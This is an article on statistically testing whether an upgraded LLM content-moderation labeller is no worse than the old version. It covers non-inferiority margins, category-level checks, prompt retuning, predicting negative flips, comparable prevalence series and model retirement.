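| 400 | 18 | 17 | −0.3 points | 1.0 | −2.7 points | Passes |
| 100 | 8 | 5 | −3.0 points | 0.58 | −8.9 points | Fails |

The last result shows why a high p-value isn't enough. The test found no significant fall, but it was too small to rule out a fall of almost 9 points.

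*Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026) gives an example in which the new version is worse by 0.20, the margin is 0.05 and the standard error is 0.10. A platform that accepts any version not shown to be worse by more than the margin would release this one 56% of the time, compared with less than 0.1% if it required evidence that the version is within the margin.

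The stricter rule also rejects some good versions. With 400 violating items and d = 11%, a version exactly as sensitive as the old one would pass a 4-point margin 78% of the time and a 3-point margin 57% of the time.

Sensitivity and the false positive rate need separate margins. At a prevalence of 0.5%, a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, losing 4 points of sensitivity would lower the measured rate by 3.6%, and adding 0.02 points to the false positive rate would raise it by the same amount. Youden's J can hide this difference. Tian and colleagues prefer GPT-4.1 to GPT-4o partly because its J is 1.3 points higher. At a prevalence of 0.5%, with the same error rates, GPT-4.1 would catch only 12 more violations per 100,000 posts and raise about 1,100 more false alarms.

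Medical researchers use the same approach for diagnostic tests. Shan, Amei and Young (2015), in *Efficient Noninferiority Testing Procedures for Simultaneously Assessing Sensitivity and Specificity*, require a new test to pass on both sensitivity and specificity. They found that the usual approximation is too lenient in small samples. With 20 sick and 20 healthy patients and margins of 5 points, it wrongly accepted 13% of new tests that were exactly 5 points worse on both, instead of the intended 5%.

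However, their own procedure is risky for a platform because it sets a looser threshold of about 22% for each measure, so that the two multiply to 5%. A labeller just outside the margin on sensitivity but clearly fine on false positives could then pass about 22% of the time. Applying the 5% threshold to each measure avoids this.

A gold set is too small to test a margin of 0.02 points, since one item out of 400 clean ones is 0.25 points. Live posts are better. Suppose both versions label 100,000 random posts and disagree on 130, and experts review only those. Of the 75 they judge harmless, 40 are new false alarms and 35 are old ones that the new version avoids. The false positive rate has risen by 0.005 points, with an upper limit of 0.019, so the new version just passes.

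Reviewing the other 99,870 posts would show the false positive rate but wouldn't alter the estimated change. The 130 posts are likely to be difficult, so experts should judge them without knowing which version flagged which post.

### Checking each content category

An overall pass can hide a failure in one category, and Ma and colleagues recommend a separate threshold for each slice of the data. A clear overall difference can also depend on a few categories. Kotawala compared two models that were 6.6 points apart on MMLU-Pro, a test covering 14 subject categories. If the questions were independent, 432 of them would have been enough to detect the gap. But the gap came mainly from certain subjects, and accounting for this raised the number of questions needed to 13,621.

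Most categories contain too few items for a firm conclusion. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026), which compares detectors of AI-written text, uses an exact version of McNemar's test when two detectors differ on fewer than 25 items. The exact test calculates the coin-toss probabilities directly. If a new version gets five items in a category wrong that the old one got right, and none the other way round, the exact p-value is 0.06. With six such items, it is 0.03.

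Showing that a category is safe is harder still. With 40 violating items and d = 11%, a fall of almost 9 points would still be plausible even if losses and gains were equal. A platform can allow wider margins for small categories and collect more items where misses do the most harm. Experts should also read every item whose label changed, because they may notice a pattern, such as five newly missed threats in the same dialect, long before it is statistically significant.

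Testers who check many categories normally require stronger evidence of harm in each one to limit false alarms. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* points out that this makes a bad version easier to release if the rule is to accept a version unless the test detects harm. If the new version fails in only one category, the platform can keep using the old version for that category as long as the old version is available.

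### Retuning the prompt without spoiling the test

A prompt tuned for the old model can make a good new model look bad. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026), which describes how one company moves its products between models, recommends against judging a new model with a prompt that doesn't suit it. A fair test compares the old model using its own prompt with the new model using a retuned prompt. Also running the new model with the old prompt shows how much of the change in results comes from the model alone.

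The engineers need to retune on different items from the ones they test on, because scores on the items used for tuning come out too high. Suppose they try 20 equally good prompts on 200 violating items and choose the one with the highest score. If the prompts' results have a correlation of 0.5, the chosen prompt's sensitivity will look almost 3 points too high on average, enough to hide most of a 4-point fall.

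The platform can split each category of the gold set into a tuning part and a test part, keeping posts from the same campaign together. If a version fails the test and the engineers revise the prompt, they should test the new version on fresh items. If each attempt has a 5% risk of passing an unacceptable version, five attempts could give up to a 23% chance that one passes.

### Predicting which items will go wrong

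Predicting which items a new version gets wrong would save a platform work. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for signals that could predict "negative flips", which are cases that the old version got right and the new one got wrong. Their main analysis covers five updates to Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma models, all with downloadable weights and 7 to 9 billion parameters. The tests were multiple-choice questions, maths problems and programming tasks, and did not include content moderation.

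Negative flips, where the new version fails a case that the old one got right, were common even when a model improved overall. One Mistral update raised accuracy on the MATH test by 1.8 points, but the new version failed 55% of the problems that the old one had solved.

Some of the signals measure one version's certainty, such as the probability it gives its answer. Others measure how much the update changed the probabilities or the model's internal representation of the text. The table shows how well the new version's confidence identified negative flips. AUROC is the chance that a signal ranks a randomly chosen negative flip above a randomly chosen item of any other kind, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

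| Test | Correct answers that became wrong | AUROC, items the old version got right | AUROC, all items |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (multiple choice) | 25–29% | 0.82–0.85 | 0.59–0.63 |
| GPQA (multiple choice) | 29–47% | 0.66–0.75 | 0.54–0.60 |
| GSM8K (simpler maths) | 3–24% | 0.62–0.78 | 0.57–0.76 |
| MATH (harder maths) | 5–55% | 0.57–0.68 | 0.51–0.63 |
| HumanEval (code) | 10–25% | 0.61–0.81 | 0.55–0.79 |
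| MBPP (code) | 10–14% | 0.62–0.81 | 0.57–0.61 |

On multiple-choice questions, the task closest to yes-or-no labelling, confidence worked well only on items that the old version was known to have got right. Without expert labels, a platform doesn't know which posts the old version got right. Signals that compare the two versions helped most often on code and harder maths. No signal was best everywhere, and combining signals rarely beat using the best one alone.

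Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of items back to the old version. In three selected cases, the better signal caught 29% to 40% of the negative flips. Accuracy clearly improved in only one case, by 1.8 points. Gains were limited because the old version got some items wrong that the new one would have answered correctly.

These results give a platform no reason to rerun only part of its gold set. Calculating the new version's confidence already requires running it on every item, and the gold items have expert labels, so a full rerun identifies every negative flip exactly. Rerunning only the items on which the old version was unsure would be unsafe, because the old version's low confidence predicted negative flips fairly well on MMLU-Pro (0.74 to 0.84) but hardly at all on HumanEval (0.44 to 0.64). Many of the signals also require internal data that closed models' APIs don't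 provide.

### Keeping a published series comparable

A new version that passes its tests can still change a published prevalence figure by a few per cent. To measure the change, the platform can have both versions label the same daily samples for several weeks. If they label 50,000 random posts a day for four weeks and disagree on 0.13% of them, the platform can estimate the difference between their prevalence figures to within about 0.006 percentage points. Dobi and colleagues run a similar check when they update the risk score used for sampling, and confirm that the old and new scores give the same prevalence within statistical uncertainty.

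Joining the two series by multiplying the old figures by the ratio of new to old can make the earlier figures wrong. Suppose the new version has the same 90% sensitivity but a false positive rate of 0.15% instead of 0.10%. At a true prevalence of 0.5%, its figure is 9% higher than the old version's. When true prevalence was 0.25%, the old version's figure was 0.32%, and the new version's would have been 0.37%. Raising the old figure by 9% gives only 0.35%. Adding the 0.05-percentage-point gap would work here, but not if sensitivity had changed too.

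Relabelling stored samples with the new version avoids this problem. For a platform with 50,000 posts a day, relabelling one day's posts from each week of the past year takes 2.6 million labels. Pinterest's system processes over a million items a day, so it would finish in less than three days.

However, the stored samples may be incomplete. Dobi and colleagues keep theirs under retention limits, and a platform may no longer hold posts that it or its users deleted. If violating posts are more likely to be missing, the relabelled history will understate past violations. Comparing the old version's original labels on the surviving posts with its labels on the full sample would reveal this.

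The published chart should mark the date of the switch, show both versions' figures for the weeks when both ran, and indicate which past figures use new labels. Relabelling makes the figures comparable, but they still contain the new version's errors, so the platform has to re-estimate sensitivity and the false positive rate from a fresh validation sample before it corrects the new figures. It also has to set new baselines for its drift monitors.

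### When the old version disappears first

After a provider shuts a model down, every request to it fails (*When the Model Retires*, 2026). Anthropic gave 60 to 114 days' notice for the Claude 3 models it retired between October 2025 and April 2026. The company in *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* has to move its products to new models about once a year.

A paired test can use stored labels from the old version, so a platform can run the test even after that version is retired. The LLM can produce these labels in hours, while expert labels take weeks, so a platform that learns the old version will be retired should collect the LLM labels first. It can run the old version on the whole gold set and a large store of recent posts, then add daily samples until the shutdown. Experts can review the posts afterwards, and the platform can compare any later candidate's labels with the stored ones.

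*Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator* (2026) shows that this works. Groq had named replacements for two Llama models used as evaluators, and the paper compared stored answers to 50 cases without running any model again. One replacement differed from the model it replaced in 19 cases, and the other in 32. The 32 differences are less informative because the old model in that pair had approved 98% of the cases, so any stricter model would often differ from it. But the 19 differences are enough to show that a replacement needs testing even when the provider recommends it.

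If the test isn't finished when the old model is shut down, the platform can publish the new figures as provisional and avoid comparing them with earlier ones. For enforcement, it can have human reviewers handle the categories in which the new model hasn't passed, or use another model that has already passed.

Comparing the versions is harder if the platform kept only the old version's overall scores. The platform can still check whether the new version meets a fixed standard, such as a sensitivity above 85%, but it can't tell which items the two versions classified differently. Detecting a fall from 90% to 85% then takes about 680 items for the new version instead of 340. Even 680 is enough only if the old score came from a sample at least as large.
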